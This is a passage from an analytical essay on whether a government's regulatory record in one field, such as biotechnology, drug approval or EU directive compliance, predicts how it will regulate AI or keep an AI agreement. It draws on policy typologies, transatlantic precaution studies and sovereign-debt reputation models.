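- Constituent policy, such as setting up an agency, is remote and works through the surroundings.

Lowi expected each type of policy to produce its own kind of conflict. Grover Cleveland, US president in the 1880s and 1890s, usually left legislation to Congress, and he played no effective part in framing an important tariff. Yet he fought hard to repeal the Silver Purchase Act, which concerned the currency. Congressional committees could trade tariffs among themselves as favours, but they could not do this with the currency. The president and the constitution were the same in both cases, so Lowi attributes the difference to the issue.

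Lowi's scheme is less helpful with AI than his slogan suggests. A rule on drug approval and a rule on AI safety are both regulatory policy, so he would expect them to produce similar conflicts. He would expect regulating AI companies to produce different conflicts from subsidising them. Heinelt reports doubts that Lowi's thesis can explain individual sectors such as pensions or migration. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* adds that the boundaries between categories were hard to draw in practice, and that older agencies always seemed to run several types of policy at once.

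James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, classified policies more finely. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) explains that he considered whether the costs and benefits of a policy change each fall on a few people or on many. A lecture slide titled *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out the results. If a few gain and a few others bear the costs, as in telecommunications, organised interests fight each other. If a few gain and everyone bears a small cost, as with river and harbour works, the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly. If costs and benefits are both spread widely, as with increases in welfare, the outcome depends on majority opinion. Reform is hardest when the public gains and a few bear the costs, as with closing a tax loophole, because the losers are organised and the winners are not, so somebody has to mobilise the public.

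Strict safety rules for AI belong in that last group, since a few developers would bear most of the direct cost. A visible disaster makes reform easier. A few firms are also easier to inspect than thousands, though they may lobby better. If the armed forces want the technology, the government is a customer as well as a regulator.

### What the two theories predict for AI

If national styles are strong, each government will regulate AI the way it regulated biotechnology. The United States would rely on existing law and let courts settle disputes, Britain would set up an expert body, and Germany would want a statute. Their approaches would differ about as much as they did for biotechnology.

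If sectors matter more than national habits, those governments will come to regulate AI in similar ways, and each will treat AI differently from embryos or viruses. The best evidence about how China will govern AI would then be how other countries govern it, and China's record of governing its laboratories would be of little use.

Drexel and Kelley's argument depends on the national-style theory being true. Tegmark points out that virtually every country has safety standards for drugs and aircraft, which is the similarity across nations that the policy-sector approach predicts. But under that approach, he can't assume that AI will follow the same pattern unless its politics resemble those of drugs.

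### Comparing the same fields in several countries

A study of one country cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a government is strict with laboratories and lax with AI. That may be a national peculiarity, or every government may do the same. A study of one field in many countries has the opposite weakness, because it can find national differences without showing whether they recur elsewhere. Freeman's proposal was to study policymaking within specific sectors across several nations. Levi-Faur works out what each possible result would mean:

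| | Fields are alike within each country | Fields differ within each country |
|---|---|---|
| Countries are alike | Neither theory fits, so look for a worldwide cause | Supports the policy-sector approach |
| Countries differ | Supports national styles | Supports both, so ask when each applies |

A country's record in one technology can still help predict its record in another under the bottom-right result. If one country scores 70 on biotechnology and 50 on AI, while another scores 50 and 30, AI is harder to govern in both, but the first country still leads by 20 points. Its biotechnology record correctly predicts its lead on AI, even though the difference between technologies is as large as the difference between countries. The forecast fails only if the lead shrinks or reverses, for instance because the second country also scores 50 on AI.

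The answer depends largely on which cases a researcher chooses. In *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), Steven Vogel (not the David Vogel of the pollution study) compared five industries in five countries and found that the main differences were between countries. Levi-Faur admires the design but points out that it favoured this finding. Britain and Japan, the two countries Vogel studied most closely, were very different, while his two main industries, telecommunications and finance, were both global and changing fast. A tougher test would compare similar countries, such as Britain and the United States, across industries that have little in common.

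Levi-Faur also names two influences whose effects can look like evidence for either theory. An international agreement can make countries behave alike in one field, and a change of era can alter every field at once. He expects a study with enough cases to find some support for every pattern. The useful question is therefore how much of the variation each pattern explains, and David Vogel's later work on precaution provides some of the evidence.

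### Experimentation as China's style

Later scholars have extended the idea of national styles beyond Western Europe. In *Experimentalism as a policy style*, Qian argues that China's style is local experimentation. Top leaders must approve every major decision, but many policies are written in very general terms, and bureaucrats fill in much of the detail locally. Getting these officials to do what the leaders want is difficult, and Qian discusses how the leaders use incentives to motivate them. Xue Lan's description of regulating AI quickly and patching the gaps later would fit this style well.

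The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this process experimentation "under hierarchy", because the central government backs local trials and decides which to extend. The process can be slow. The Tokyo Foundation recounts his example of bankruptcy law, where work began in 1983 and led to a national statute in 2007. Trials can also make a policy look better than it is, because a rule that works in Shenzhen may not work in a poor province. *Policy Experimentation in China*, which collected data on four decades of trials, found that more than 80 per cent favoured economically more developed places.

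John Yasuda's *Explaining Policy Failure in China* offers the most useful evidence here because it follows this one style through three sectors. Yasuda conducted more than 200 interviews between 2013 and 2019 with regulators and people in the industries they oversee. In aviation, a single central agency ran the experiments. Flying became much safer, but the agency later failed to fix severe delays, partly because officials in a punitive hierarchy were afraid to try anything new. In finance, several ministries issued trial rules that worked against one another, and reformers could not tell which to drop. In food safety, local governments built model production zones with different standards, which clashed once the market became national.

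With the same general style of regulation, China made air travel safer but struggled to make food safe. Yasuda attributes the difference to how each sector organised its experiments. He built that explanation from these three cases, so they can't test it, but they do show how little a national label predicts by itself. A forecaster would also have to know which sector AI resembles. Seven Chinese agencies jointly issued the interim rules on generative AI in 2023, an arrangement that looks more like finance than aviation.

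China's style of regulation may be changing. Many scholars think Xi Jinping's centralisation of power has paralysed local policy experiments, although Heffer and Schubert (2023) dispute this in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*. If centralisation has had that effect, older Chinese records come from a system that no longer works the same way.

### Biotechnology and AI, feature by feature

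Under the policy-sector approach, "biotechnology" is too broad a category to be a precedent, because editing human genes, growing modified crops and studying dangerous pathogens have different beneficiaries and opponents.

| Feature | Human gene editing | Modified crops | Pathogen research | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Patients and a few drug firms | Seed companies and farmers | Public health, vaccine makers | Developers, chip makers, users across the economy |
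| Who pays for strict rules | Those firms, and patients who wait | Seed companies, exporting farmers | Scientists and their institutes | A few very rich firms, and their customers |
| Visibility of harm | Often an identifiable patient or child | Diffuse and disputed | Hidden until an outbreak, and its source may stay unclear | Everyday harms often visible, the worst ones still forecasts |
| Number of actors | Specialist laboratories and clinics | A few big seed firms, millions of farmers | Specialist laboratories, many of them public | A few leading developers, vast numbers of users |
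| Military demand | Low | Low | Defensive work allowed, weapons banned | High |

The commercial stakes differ greatly between technologies. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for rare blood disorders, at an American list price of $2.2 million per patient. Modified crops are a much bigger business, and they cover more than 90 per cent of American land planted with maize, soybeans or cotton. AI involves far more money than either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Research on dangerous pathogens earns little by itself, so few companies would fight to protect it.

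The difference in military use matters at least as much. Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and guide drones, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Of the three biotechnologies, only pathogen research has a serious military history, and a treaty bans biological weapons, while no comparable treaty covers AI. The technologies also differ in how much of the work outsiders can see, which affects whether anyone would detect a breach.

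Each biotechnology therefore resembles AI in a different way. Modified crops are the closest precedent for whether a government will restrain a profitable industry with a few dominant firms. Pathogen research is a closer precedent for whether it will control research that could kill large numbers of people and that its armed forces also follow. Human gene editing is probably the weakest precedent, although it supplies Drexel and Kelley's best-known example. A government can ban edited babies without angering its generals or much of its industry, so a strict record there is little evidence of whether it would restrain AI. A lax record would be more worrying, but only if other governments had done better, because the government would have failed where the pressure against regulation was weak.

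## Statistical comparisons across risks, technologies and laws

Measuring the state effect properly would require scoring many states on many technologies and checking whether the same states consistently scored higher. Several groups have made parts of this comparison. One compared Europe with the United States on a hundred risks. Others compared a handful of countries on two biotechnologies, or European Union members on how faithfully they carry out the same laws.

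### A hundred risks in Europe and the United States

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a random sample of 100 risks instead of starting, as such comparisons usually do, with famous disputes like the one over hormones in beef. They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic studies of what people worry about, which gave them 11,992 entries. They then dropped entries from other parts of the world, merged duplicates and removed a few risks that no government could regulate. That left 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew the 100.

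For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers separately judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules, then settled their differences by discussion. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. A side that regulated a risk first counted as stricter every year until the other caught up, so the score depends on how early each side acted as well as how strictly. The researchers also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3, which let the team give less weight to the less certain ones.

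Each score compares two governments facing the same risk, so a risk that is hard to regulate everywhere does not shift the score toward either one. If one government were generally stricter, the average score would differ from zero in its direction. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither average is statistically different from zero.

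Large differences could average out to zero, so the team also sorted the risks by what happened to them over the 35 years.

| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shifted towards Europe being stricter | 21 |
| Shifted towards the United States being stricter | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or something more complicated | 12 |

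The team scored 12 of the 33 ties as equal by default after finding no information about regulation on either side, perhaps because there was no regulation.

Either Europe or America stayed stricter for the whole period on 20 of the risks. Among these, guessing that the side that was stricter on one risk was also stricter on another would be right about 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. A forecaster in 1990 who wanted to know how the two would compare on some risk in 2004 would have done better to look up that same risk than to ask which was the stricter regulator. The balance between them never changed on 53 of the 100 risks, or on 41 of 88 when the blanks are excluded.

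Hammitt and colleagues concluded that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation" and that policy depends on the particular risk. This is strong evidence against a large state effect in Europe and the United States, the two places they studied. It is much weaker evidence about governments in general, because both places are rich, democratic and heavily regulated. A state effect could distinguish both from China or Russia without appearing in a comparison of Europe with the United States.

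The scores also cover only the first of the four kinds of conduct, writing rules, and not whether anybody enforced them. They don't distinguish a slightly stricter rule from a far stricter one, and every risk counts equally, however many people it kills.

The averages also make the scoring look more exact than it was. When the researchers had good information on American rules and little on European ones, one tended to call a tie and the other to score the United States as stricter. Over the whole period their averages differed by about 0.1, which is more than either overall average differed from zero. Both researchers' scores showed no trend until about 1990 and then a slight shift towards Europe.

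### Did the two sides swap places?

That slight movement contrasts with David Vogel's view that the change was large. In the 1980s he argued that countries have lasting styles of regulation, but he later argued that Europe and the United States had traded theirs. His summary of the book that makes this case, The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), dates the change to around 1990. For three decades before that, he writes, American standards were likely to be stricter, for example on pesticides, car exhaust, ozone-depleting chemicals and new drug approvals. After 1990 the European Union was more likely to take the lead, with bans on hormones in beef and antibiotics in animal feed, limits on genetically modified crops, a comprehensive law on chemicals and measures on climate change.

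Vogel gives three causes. First, the European public grew more alarmed about such risks, while Americans became more content with the protection they had. Second, regulation lost its bipartisan support in Washington in the 1990s, when the parties split over it, but this did not happen in Europe. Third, American courts and agencies increasingly demanded a formal risk assessment before they would accept a new rule. European officials, after several scandals over rules that had been too lax, gave themselves more freedom to act under uncertainty.

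Hammitt and colleagues tested whether rules had become stricter in Europe relative to America, and found only a small shift in that direction. Between the first and last five years of the study, the average score moved towards Europe by 0.06 with the confidence weights and by 0.12 without them. A change of 0.06 is equivalent to three risks in a hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, with nothing else changing, and 0.12 is equivalent to six. Part of even this small shift may not be real, because the team worked in America and found old European rules harder to trace than old American ones.

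Several members of the team expanded the work into a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which adds a dozen case studies to the count. In 2013 a law journal ran a set of reviews of this book and Vogel's, and Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues answered them in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013). They say Vogel chose prominent cases and generalised from them, like the blind men in the fable who each judge an elephant by the one part they touch.

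When the two camps studied the same case, they almost always reached the same conclusion. Both found that Europe had been stricter than America since 1990 on hormones in beef, genetically modified foods, chemicals and climate change, and that European and American regulation of new drugs had converged. The exception is mad cow disease, on which Wiener's side rates America as stricter, especially because of its rules on who may give blood. Both books also reject the idea that Americans are culturally more inclined to take risks than Europeans.

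Vogel and Wiener and colleagues disagree about which cases to count. According to Wiener and colleagues, Vogel meant his claim to cover only important public risks caused by business decisions, and he suspected that a count weighted by importance would show a bigger shift. They reply that this limit is arbitrary and excludes terrorism and infected blood, on which the United States was stricter. In their preliminary coding, business caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, and only five of those, or 6 per cent, switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. On weighting by importance, they point out that smoking and fine particles in the air probably kill more people than any other risk in either book, and that American policy on both became relatively stricter after 1990.

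The objection that the timing doesn't fit Vogel's third cause is a good one. The US government was already requiring cost-benefit studies of new rules a decade before 1990, and the EU began a similar practice in 2001.

The 6 per cent is less decisive than it looks because it counts only full reversals. It leaves out risks on which the two sides began level and Europe moved ahead, which are also part of what Vogel describes. The table gives a fairer comparison, with 21 risks that moved towards Europe and 14 that moved towards America. That is still a modest difference, far short of Europe and America changing places. The disagreement may also arise partly because Vogel and Hammitt and colleagues define America differently. Vogel's claim is about the federal government, and he notes that California and other states have copied European rules. Hammitt and colleagues counted a state's law whenever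 it was earlier or stricter than the federal one. If California copied a European rule and the federal government did not, Vogel would see a shift towards Europe where Hammitt and colleagues might see a tie.

The random sample is plainly better evidence of how common the shift was, but it may not be what someone forecasting AI policy needs. It includes risks from sport, work and crime, and AI resembles few of these. AI seems more like Vogel's cases, which are contested products of large industries. But Vogel chose his cases by hand. To test his claim, a researcher would first list all the risks of that kind and then see which government regulated them more strictly.

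Two other comparisons support Wiener's findings, though neither is independent of his work. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already compared hormones in beef, where the EU was stricter, with mad cow disease in donated blood, where the United States was stricter. None of the five kinds of explanation they tried, which included trade protection, legal systems and public perceptions of risk, explained the whole pattern. IRGC's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017) grew out of a study for the European Parliament and covers food, cars, chemicals and drugs. It found differences in both directions even within food, where Europe was stricter on antibiotics in farm animals and the United States was stricter on trans fats and unpasteurised milk products. American limits on car exhaust were also tighter, and regulators enforced them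 more vigorously. For its claim about the overall balance, however, IRGC relies on the same sample of 100 risks. Because of this overlap, these works should count as little more than one study.

### What a reversal does to an old record

If Vogel is right, a forecaster in 1985 could have relied on an accurate record of how America and Europe regulated pesticides, car exhaust and new drugs, and still have wrongly predicted that America would regulate modified crops more strictly than Europe. The forecast would have failed because the politics behind that record was about to change. In Vogel's account, some of the largest expansions of federal environmental regulation came under two Republican presidents, Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush. The record from those years reflects support from both parties, so it stops being useful for prediction when one party no longer backs such rules.

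One of Tegmark's main examples of a country setting standards out of self-interest is drug approval, which is on Vogel's list of American strictness from before 1990. The standards are still in force, but they support Tegmark's argument less than a new law would, because they don't show that Congress would pass their equivalent today.

If Hammitt and colleagues are right, the age of a record matters less and its field matters more, since about half the balances in their sample never changed. Either way, an old record from a different field is poor evidence. The EU adopted its AI law in 2024, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. That fits Vogel's account of Europe, but it is one more famous case.

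A forecaster can use his three causes to check whether an old record, such as one from the 1970s, is still a useful guide. The questions are whether the public is still as worried, whether the same parties still support regulation and whether the law still requires the same proof of harm. The same questions apply in a country without competitive elections, except that the second is about factions or ministries instead of parties.

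### Embryos and crops in the same countries

Comparing two biotechnologies is an easier test of carry-over. If a country's conduct doesn't carry over from one use of genetics and cell biology to another, it is unlikely to carry over to software. *The Politics of Biotechnology in North America and Europe* (2006), edited by Éric Montpetit, Christine Rothmayr and Frédéric Varone, examines assisted reproduction and genetically modified crops in nine countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. Assisted reproduction here includes fertility treatment and, in most of the chapters' source material, embryo research.

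Two papers by members of the project place five of the nine countries on both scales: *Courts and the Biotechnology Revolution* (Rothmayr Allison and L’Espérance, 2006) and *Regulating Red and Green Biotechnologies in Belgium* (Varone and Schiffino, 2004).

| Country | Assisted reproduction | Modified crops and food |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Permissive | Permissive |
| Belgium | Permissive | Intermediate |
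| Canada | Clear limits, but open access | Permissive |
| Germany | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| Switzerland | Restrictive | Restrictive |

The policies behind these labels differ widely. Switzerland banned egg donation, embryo donation, surrogacy and the freezing of embryos, and it limited fertility treatment to heterosexual couples. It also required authorisation and labelling for genetically modified food. In the United States, a 1992 federal law required fertility clinics to report their success rates but left treatment practices to the medical profession. Canada banned all cloning and the creation of embryos for research, but its law protects the right of unmarried and homosexual couples to be treated.

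The five countries are clearly somewhat consistent across the two technologies. Of the ten possible pairs of countries, six have the same country stricter on both technologies, and three are tied on at least one. In the remaining pair, Belgium and Canada, one country is stricter on embryos and the other on crops. Knowing how strict each country was on embryos would have allowed a fair guess about crops, and a much better one than one would expect from the sample of 100 risks. One reason may be that these five countries differ more from each other than Europe as a whole differs from America.

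Adding the remaining countries would probably break the pattern. Jasanoff's comparison found that Britain was permissive on embryos and reluctant about crops, and the book's chapter on Britain is presented as a "contrast of two sectors". Its chapter on Sweden also aims to explain differences between the two policies. Germany does fit the pattern, since Jasanoff (2008) describes it as perhaps the most cautious of Europe's leading powers on both technologies.

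Even the American entry depends on what one counts. McManigal (2013), in an Oxford thesis, calls the United States permissive on modified crops but restrictive on stem-cell research. Rothmayr Allison and L'Espérance describe the same limits on federal money for stem-cell research but still call the country permissive, because fertility clinics could do almost as they liked. Both descriptions are accurate. America's record on modified crops matches its record on fertility treatment but conflicts with its record on stem cells. Anyone who calls a country "strict on biotechnology" has chosen which technologies to count, often without noticing.

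Two records can also match by accident. The book's chapter on the United States is titled "Different Paths to the Same Result". The White House chose in 1986 to rely on existing product laws for crops. Every attempt at a comprehensive federal law on fertility treatment failed because Congress could not agree, so clinics kept their freedom. Varone, Rothmayr Allison and Montpetit (2006), in *Regulating biomedicine in Europe and North America*, call one such route "designing by non-decisions" and contrast it with policies that elites settle among themselves or that follow wide consultation. A government that chose to be permissive may well choose it again, but one that was permissive through deadlock will be permissive about the next technology only if that technology also divides it.

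Belgium was a pioneer in both genetically modified plants and assisted reproduction, but it regulated them very differently. Its scientists helped create the first genetically modified plants in 1983, and doctors in Brussels developed a method of injecting a single sperm into an egg, which led to a first birth in 1992. Fertility centres needed no official licence until 1999, and a 2003 law permitted research on embryos. Varone and Schiffino say the country seemed a "bioethical paradise" for doctors and patients. Seed companies, by contrast, needed permission from regional ministers for laboratory work and from a federal minister for field trials and sales, and a food-safety agency then checked what they sold.

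To explain this, Varone and Schiffino asked experts to pick the most influential organisations in each field from lists of more than ninety. For fertility, they named mainly hospitals, the national bioethics committee and two political parties. Doctors were at the centre of a small, stable group and largely regulated themselves. For crops, they named Greenpeace, green parties, Bayer, research institutes and a biosafety council. These groups were loosely connected and disagreed about nearly everything. Catholic and secular Belgians also disagreed deeply about embryos, but fertility policymaking stayed calm because so few people took part in it.

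Varone and Schiffino also considered national institutions, which worked differently in the two fields. Belgium's parties were more active on crops, and its regions and federal government had a clear division of labour on crops but none on fertility. The third influence was the European Union, which had directives on modified organisms but put much less pressure on members to harmonise fertility rules. Shared law of this kind makes countries more alike on crops regardless of their own habits, so Germany's record on crops is partly a result of EU law.

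The Belgian case suggests that the better precedent for AI depends on who shapes the rules, and not on the country alone. Fertility treatment is the better precedent if a few laboratories and their advisers write the rules, while crops are the better one if unions, churches, artists and campaigners win a say.

### Keeping the same laws in different fields

The studies so far compare the rules that governments chose. In the European Union, researchers can compare how well governments carry out rules they have already accepted, across many states and fields at once. Much of EU law takes the form of directives, which set a goal and a deadline and leave each member to write the goal into its own law, a step called transposition. If a member transposes a directive late or wrongly, or fails to apply it, the European Commission can open an infringement case, which begins with a letter and can end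 at the Court of Justice.

Tanja Börzel, a political scientist in Berlin, has analysed four decades of these cases. According to the European Union Studies Association's review of her book, *Why Noncompliance?*, she tries to explain why breaches vary by state, by field and over time. The states with better records are not always those that like the EU most. Denmark and Britain, for example, did better than France and Portugal. The environment and justice and home affairs are among the fields with the most breaches. Breaches began to decline in the mid-1990s, just as the amount of legislation began to grow.

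Compliance with European law therefore depends partly on the state, and also on the policy field and the period. Lasting differences between states across so many laws are hard to attribute to bad luck in one ministry. But they aren't enough to determine how large the state effect is compared with the others, or to calculate r.

Differences between fields weaken carry-over only if they change which states do best. Haverland (2011) comes closer to testing this, with 1,117 cases of transposition in five member states and eight policy sectors between 1978 and 2002. Performance differed significantly between sectors, enough to "complicate generalization from studies of only one sector". This was partly because sectors differed in the length of their deadlines, in whether the Council or the Commission had issued the directives, and in the kind of legal instrument states used to transpose them.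 The first two are features of the directives, so they would tend to help or hinder every state alike. Sector differences that arise in this way don't make a forecast that compares states less reliable.

Lateness is also very common. Haverland and Romeijn (2007) found that only 42.7 per cent of nearly 300 transpositions of social directives in Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain were on time. A forecaster therefore learns little about a government from one such missed deadline, since most governments would have missed it too. Dannwolf and Luetgert (2009), who studied 1,192 directives in nine states, note that earlier researchers used very different samples, some of transpositions and some of infringement cases. An infringement case is a breach that the Commission noticed and decided to pursue, so counts of them partly measure the Commission's attention.

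Börzel attributes breaches to a combination of a state's voting power in the EU, its administrative capacity and the political controversy that a law causes. A powerful state can resist a law, and a state with a weak civil service may fail to apply one it doesn't oppose. Power and capacity might carry over from one field to another, but controversy probably won't, because it depends on the law, and Börzel finds breaches concentrated where the EU tries to protect citizens' rights. If she is right, a poor record that comes from weak administration is a stronger reason to expect poor governance of AI than one that comes from a dispute over a single issue. Even capacity may carry over imperfectly, since a ministry with good veterinary inspectors may have nobody who can test a language model.

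### Worlds of compliance

Gerda Falkner and her colleagues proposed a stronger kind of carry-over in *Complying with Europe* (2005). They followed six labour-law directives, on subjects such as working time and parental leave, through the EU's then fifteen member states. No single explanation fit all ninety cases, but each state's way of handling the duty to comply did seem to last, and they sorted the states into three "worlds".

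Governments in the world of law observance, which included Denmark, Finland and Sweden, usually carried out a directive even when it was unwelcome at home. Those in the world of domestic politics, which included Germany and Britain, did so if the government and the main interest groups had no strong objection. Those in the world of neglect, which included France, Greece and Portugal, often did nothing about a directive until the Commission intervened.

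If this is right, a forecaster should not expect a state to comply equally well with every law, and carry-over would differ between groups of states. Denmark's record on one law would help predict its compliance with almost any other, while Germany's would help little unless the politics of the two laws were similar.

If the worlds are real, an obstacle such as a poor fit between a directive and existing national law should matter more in some of them than in others. Robert Thomson's *Same Effects in Different Worlds* (2009) tested that implication and found that such obstacles had the same effects across the worlds. Some states may well comply better than others, but this result makes it doubtful that they do so by following different rules of conduct.

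The original study could not test carry-over between fields because all six directives concerned labour law. Börzel's wider data allow a rough check. Denmark, which Falkner's group praised for its handling of labour law, also has one of the better records across European law, and France and Portugal do poorly on both. Britain is harder to place because its overall record is good, but Falkner's group thought its compliance depended on domestic politics. Three or four states are too few to establish a rule, and the overall record includes labour law, so some agreement is automatic. All of these governments also answer to the same Commission and the same court, which can fine them. Whether a state meets deadlines under that pressure is uncertain evidence of how it would treat an unenforceable AI agreement.

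## Whether a broken treaty damages trust in other fields

EU governments answer to a court that can fine them, but no court could fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement on AI. The usual explanation is that states keep such agreements so that other governments will go on trusting them. If so, the harm to a state that breaks one depends on how far the distrust spreads. A state has a general reputation if breaking its word in one issue area (the subject of a treaty or dispute) makes others doubt it in all of them, and separate reputations if they doubt it only in that area.

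Whether a broken treaty damages trust in other fields matters to a forecaster for two reasons. Governments have a strong interest in judging correctly which promises a rival will keep, so their inferences are some evidence of whether behavior in one field carries over to others. A general reputation could also cause behavior to carry over, because a government that expects one breach to damage trust in it everywhere has a reason to behave well everywhere.

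### One reputation or many

The standard view among international lawyers and many political scientists is that each state has a single reputation for reliability, which any breach lowers among all its present and future partners. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) found no detailed defence of this view, so they considered two possible defences and rejected both.

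One argument that a broken treaty damages trust in other fields is that reliability is part of a state's character, as honesty is part of a person's. If so, a state should keep all its treaties about equally well, but Downs and Jones point out that states commonly keep some much better than others. A second argument is that a state builds its reputation deliberately because trust is useful. This could explain uneven conduct, since a state may care more about being trusted in one area than in another. But other governments would notice the difference and act on it, so the state would have two reputations whether it wanted them or not.

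Downs and Jones argue instead that a state breaks a treaty when the burden of keeping it exceeds the benefit, and that recessions, elections and revolts change that burden. Suppose the benefit of one treaty normally exceeds its burden by 10, and the benefit of another by 3. A shock that adds 5 to each burden will lead the state to break only the second treaty, and a shock that adds 12 will lead it to break both. A breach of the more valuable treaty is therefore a reason to expect a breach of the other, but a breach of the less valuable treaty is much weaker evidence that the state will break the more valuable one. If a shock affects only one of the treaties, as a recession might affect a trade agreement but not a pesticide ban, a breach of that treaty is no guide to the other.

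They conclude that a breach should reduce trust in another agreement only if the same or similar pressures affect how hard both are to keep, and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. By this reasoning, a state's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention should reduce trust in its commitment to an AI agreement if, for example, fear of a rival's secret military research would make both harder to keep, and the state valued the AI agreement no more than the convention. Likewise, a state that keeps a treaty under heavy pressure, despite valuing it little, will probably keep one it values more under the same pressure.

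Downs and Jones's examples suggest that officials judge a government's reliability separately for different commitments. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills, and staff at each organisation judged it by its conduct towards them. NATO's members stayed united against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia during a trade dispute over bananas. When Haitian security forces stopped American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone rushed to reassure Germany, because no German official would have thought that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

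Governments often punish a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. This seems to contradict Downs and Jones, but they regard such sanctions as coercion rather than distrust. By their test, a government that doubts a partner's reliability will protect itself by cutting cooperation where another breach would hurt it most, while one that wants to force a change will cut cooperation where the other side has most to lose. The United States, for instance, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over its human rights record. It didn't threaten at the same time to shut China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it might have done if it had concluded that China couldn't be trusted to keep any agreement.

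This account of how a careful government should reason is persuasive, but its evidence is a handful of examples. Downs and Jones admit that researchers know little about how closely the pressures on different kinds of treaty are related. Uneven compliance is also weaker evidence for separate reputations than they suggest, because the same states may still have the best records on every kind of treaty.

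They also make an exception for new states and new regimes. Partners have no separate records of how these governments behave in different fields, so they treat an early breach as a sign of general unreliability. Something similar may happen with a new subject such as AI. No state has much of a record of keeping AI agreements, so other governments may rely on its record in other fields more than they would for trade or fisheries.

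### A default that spoils other relationships

Economists have worked out what a general reputation could accomplish if states had one, while trying to explain why governments repay foreign loans now that creditors no longer send armies to collect. In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that the difficulty of borrowing again isn't enough to deter a government from defaulting if it can still save abroad at the market rate of interest. It can keep the money it owes, invest it, and pay for its next project from savings instead of a loan.

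Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, answer with a model of two types of government. An honest government hates breaking any contract, while a normal one breaks contracts whenever it benefits from doing so. Outsiders cannot see which type they face and think there is a small chance that it is honest. A single default proves that the government is normal. If loans are the only relationship, bankers lend almost nothing, because they foresee that the benefit of a good reputation with them will eventually become too small to justify a repayment.

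Cole and Kehoe then add investors, who drill oil wells or open shops because the government has promised not to seize the proceeds. When the government defaults on a loan, the investors also learn that it is not honest, and they stop investing. The default saves one repayment but loses the benefits of investment for years. In simplified form, a normal government repays if

repayment < g × (1 − βʲ) / (1 − β)

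where g is what the investors' trust is worth to it each year, j is the number of years that trust would last, and β is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Suppose the repayment is 1.05, g is 0.2 and β is 0.95. Five years of the investors' trust are worth 0.90, so a government that expected only five would default. Six years are worth 1.06, so a government that expected six or more would repay.

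The second relationship has to last. Adding an identical group of bankers would double both the government's gain from defaulting and its loss, so its incentive to default would stay the same. *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (1997), a companion article by Cole and Kehoe, distinguishes relationships with "enduring benefits" from those whose benefits run out. They show that a mutual defence pact can serve the same role as the investors. By the same reasoning, a state would be more likely to keep an AI agreement if breaking it endangered an alliance or a long-standing trade relationship than if it endangered only another fragile agreement.

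In this model, a normal government keeps all its contracts or breaks them all, because breaking one ruins its reputation in both relationships. An observer might attribute this consistency across fields to the government's character, when the cause was its fear that one breach would ruin its reputation everywhere.

In the model, a good record may also reveal little about a government. Honest and normal governments both keep every promise while they have many years of benefits ahead of them. A promise kept during that time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no reason to change a forecast, whereas a single default shows that the government is normal. Normal governments start to default only near the end of those years, when they have little future trust left to protect. A state with a spotless record might therefore still break an AI agreement if it believed that winning the AI race would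 make other countries' trust unimportant.

Distrust spreads from loans to investment in the model because it assumes that an honest government dislikes breaking either kind of contract. Downs and Jones would reject that assumption. If outsiders thought that some governments were scrupulous only about loans, a default would not worry investors. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that other kinds of doubt about a government would produce no spillover.

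Cole and Kehoe's real example is Peru. When President Alan García took office in 1985, he limited foreign debt payments to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Money then left the country faster, and in 1987 he proposed nationalising the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe think his first actions had damaged his reputation for respecting property in general. That is plausible, but loans, oil contracts and bank shares are all property, and García was threatening all three. Peru is therefore better evidence that distrust spreads between related fields than that it would spread to an arms treaty.

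### What lenders and rivals have done

Lending to governments does seem to depend on their reputation as borrowers. The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007), in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, reports that reputations guided loans and repayments in consistent ways across three centuries. According to Tomz, investors change their opinion of a country, for better or worse, when it acts contrary to expectations, so an expected default should do less harm than a surprise. He found little evidence that creditors threatened defaulters with force, imposed trade sanctions or banded together to deny them new loans.

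The absence of trade sanctions fits the idea of separate reputations, since the penalty for default seems to have stayed within lending. But it isn't a conclusive test, because by Downs and Jones's reasoning, sanctions are coercion, not a measure of distrust. A country's partners could lose faith in its treaties after a default without imposing sanctions.

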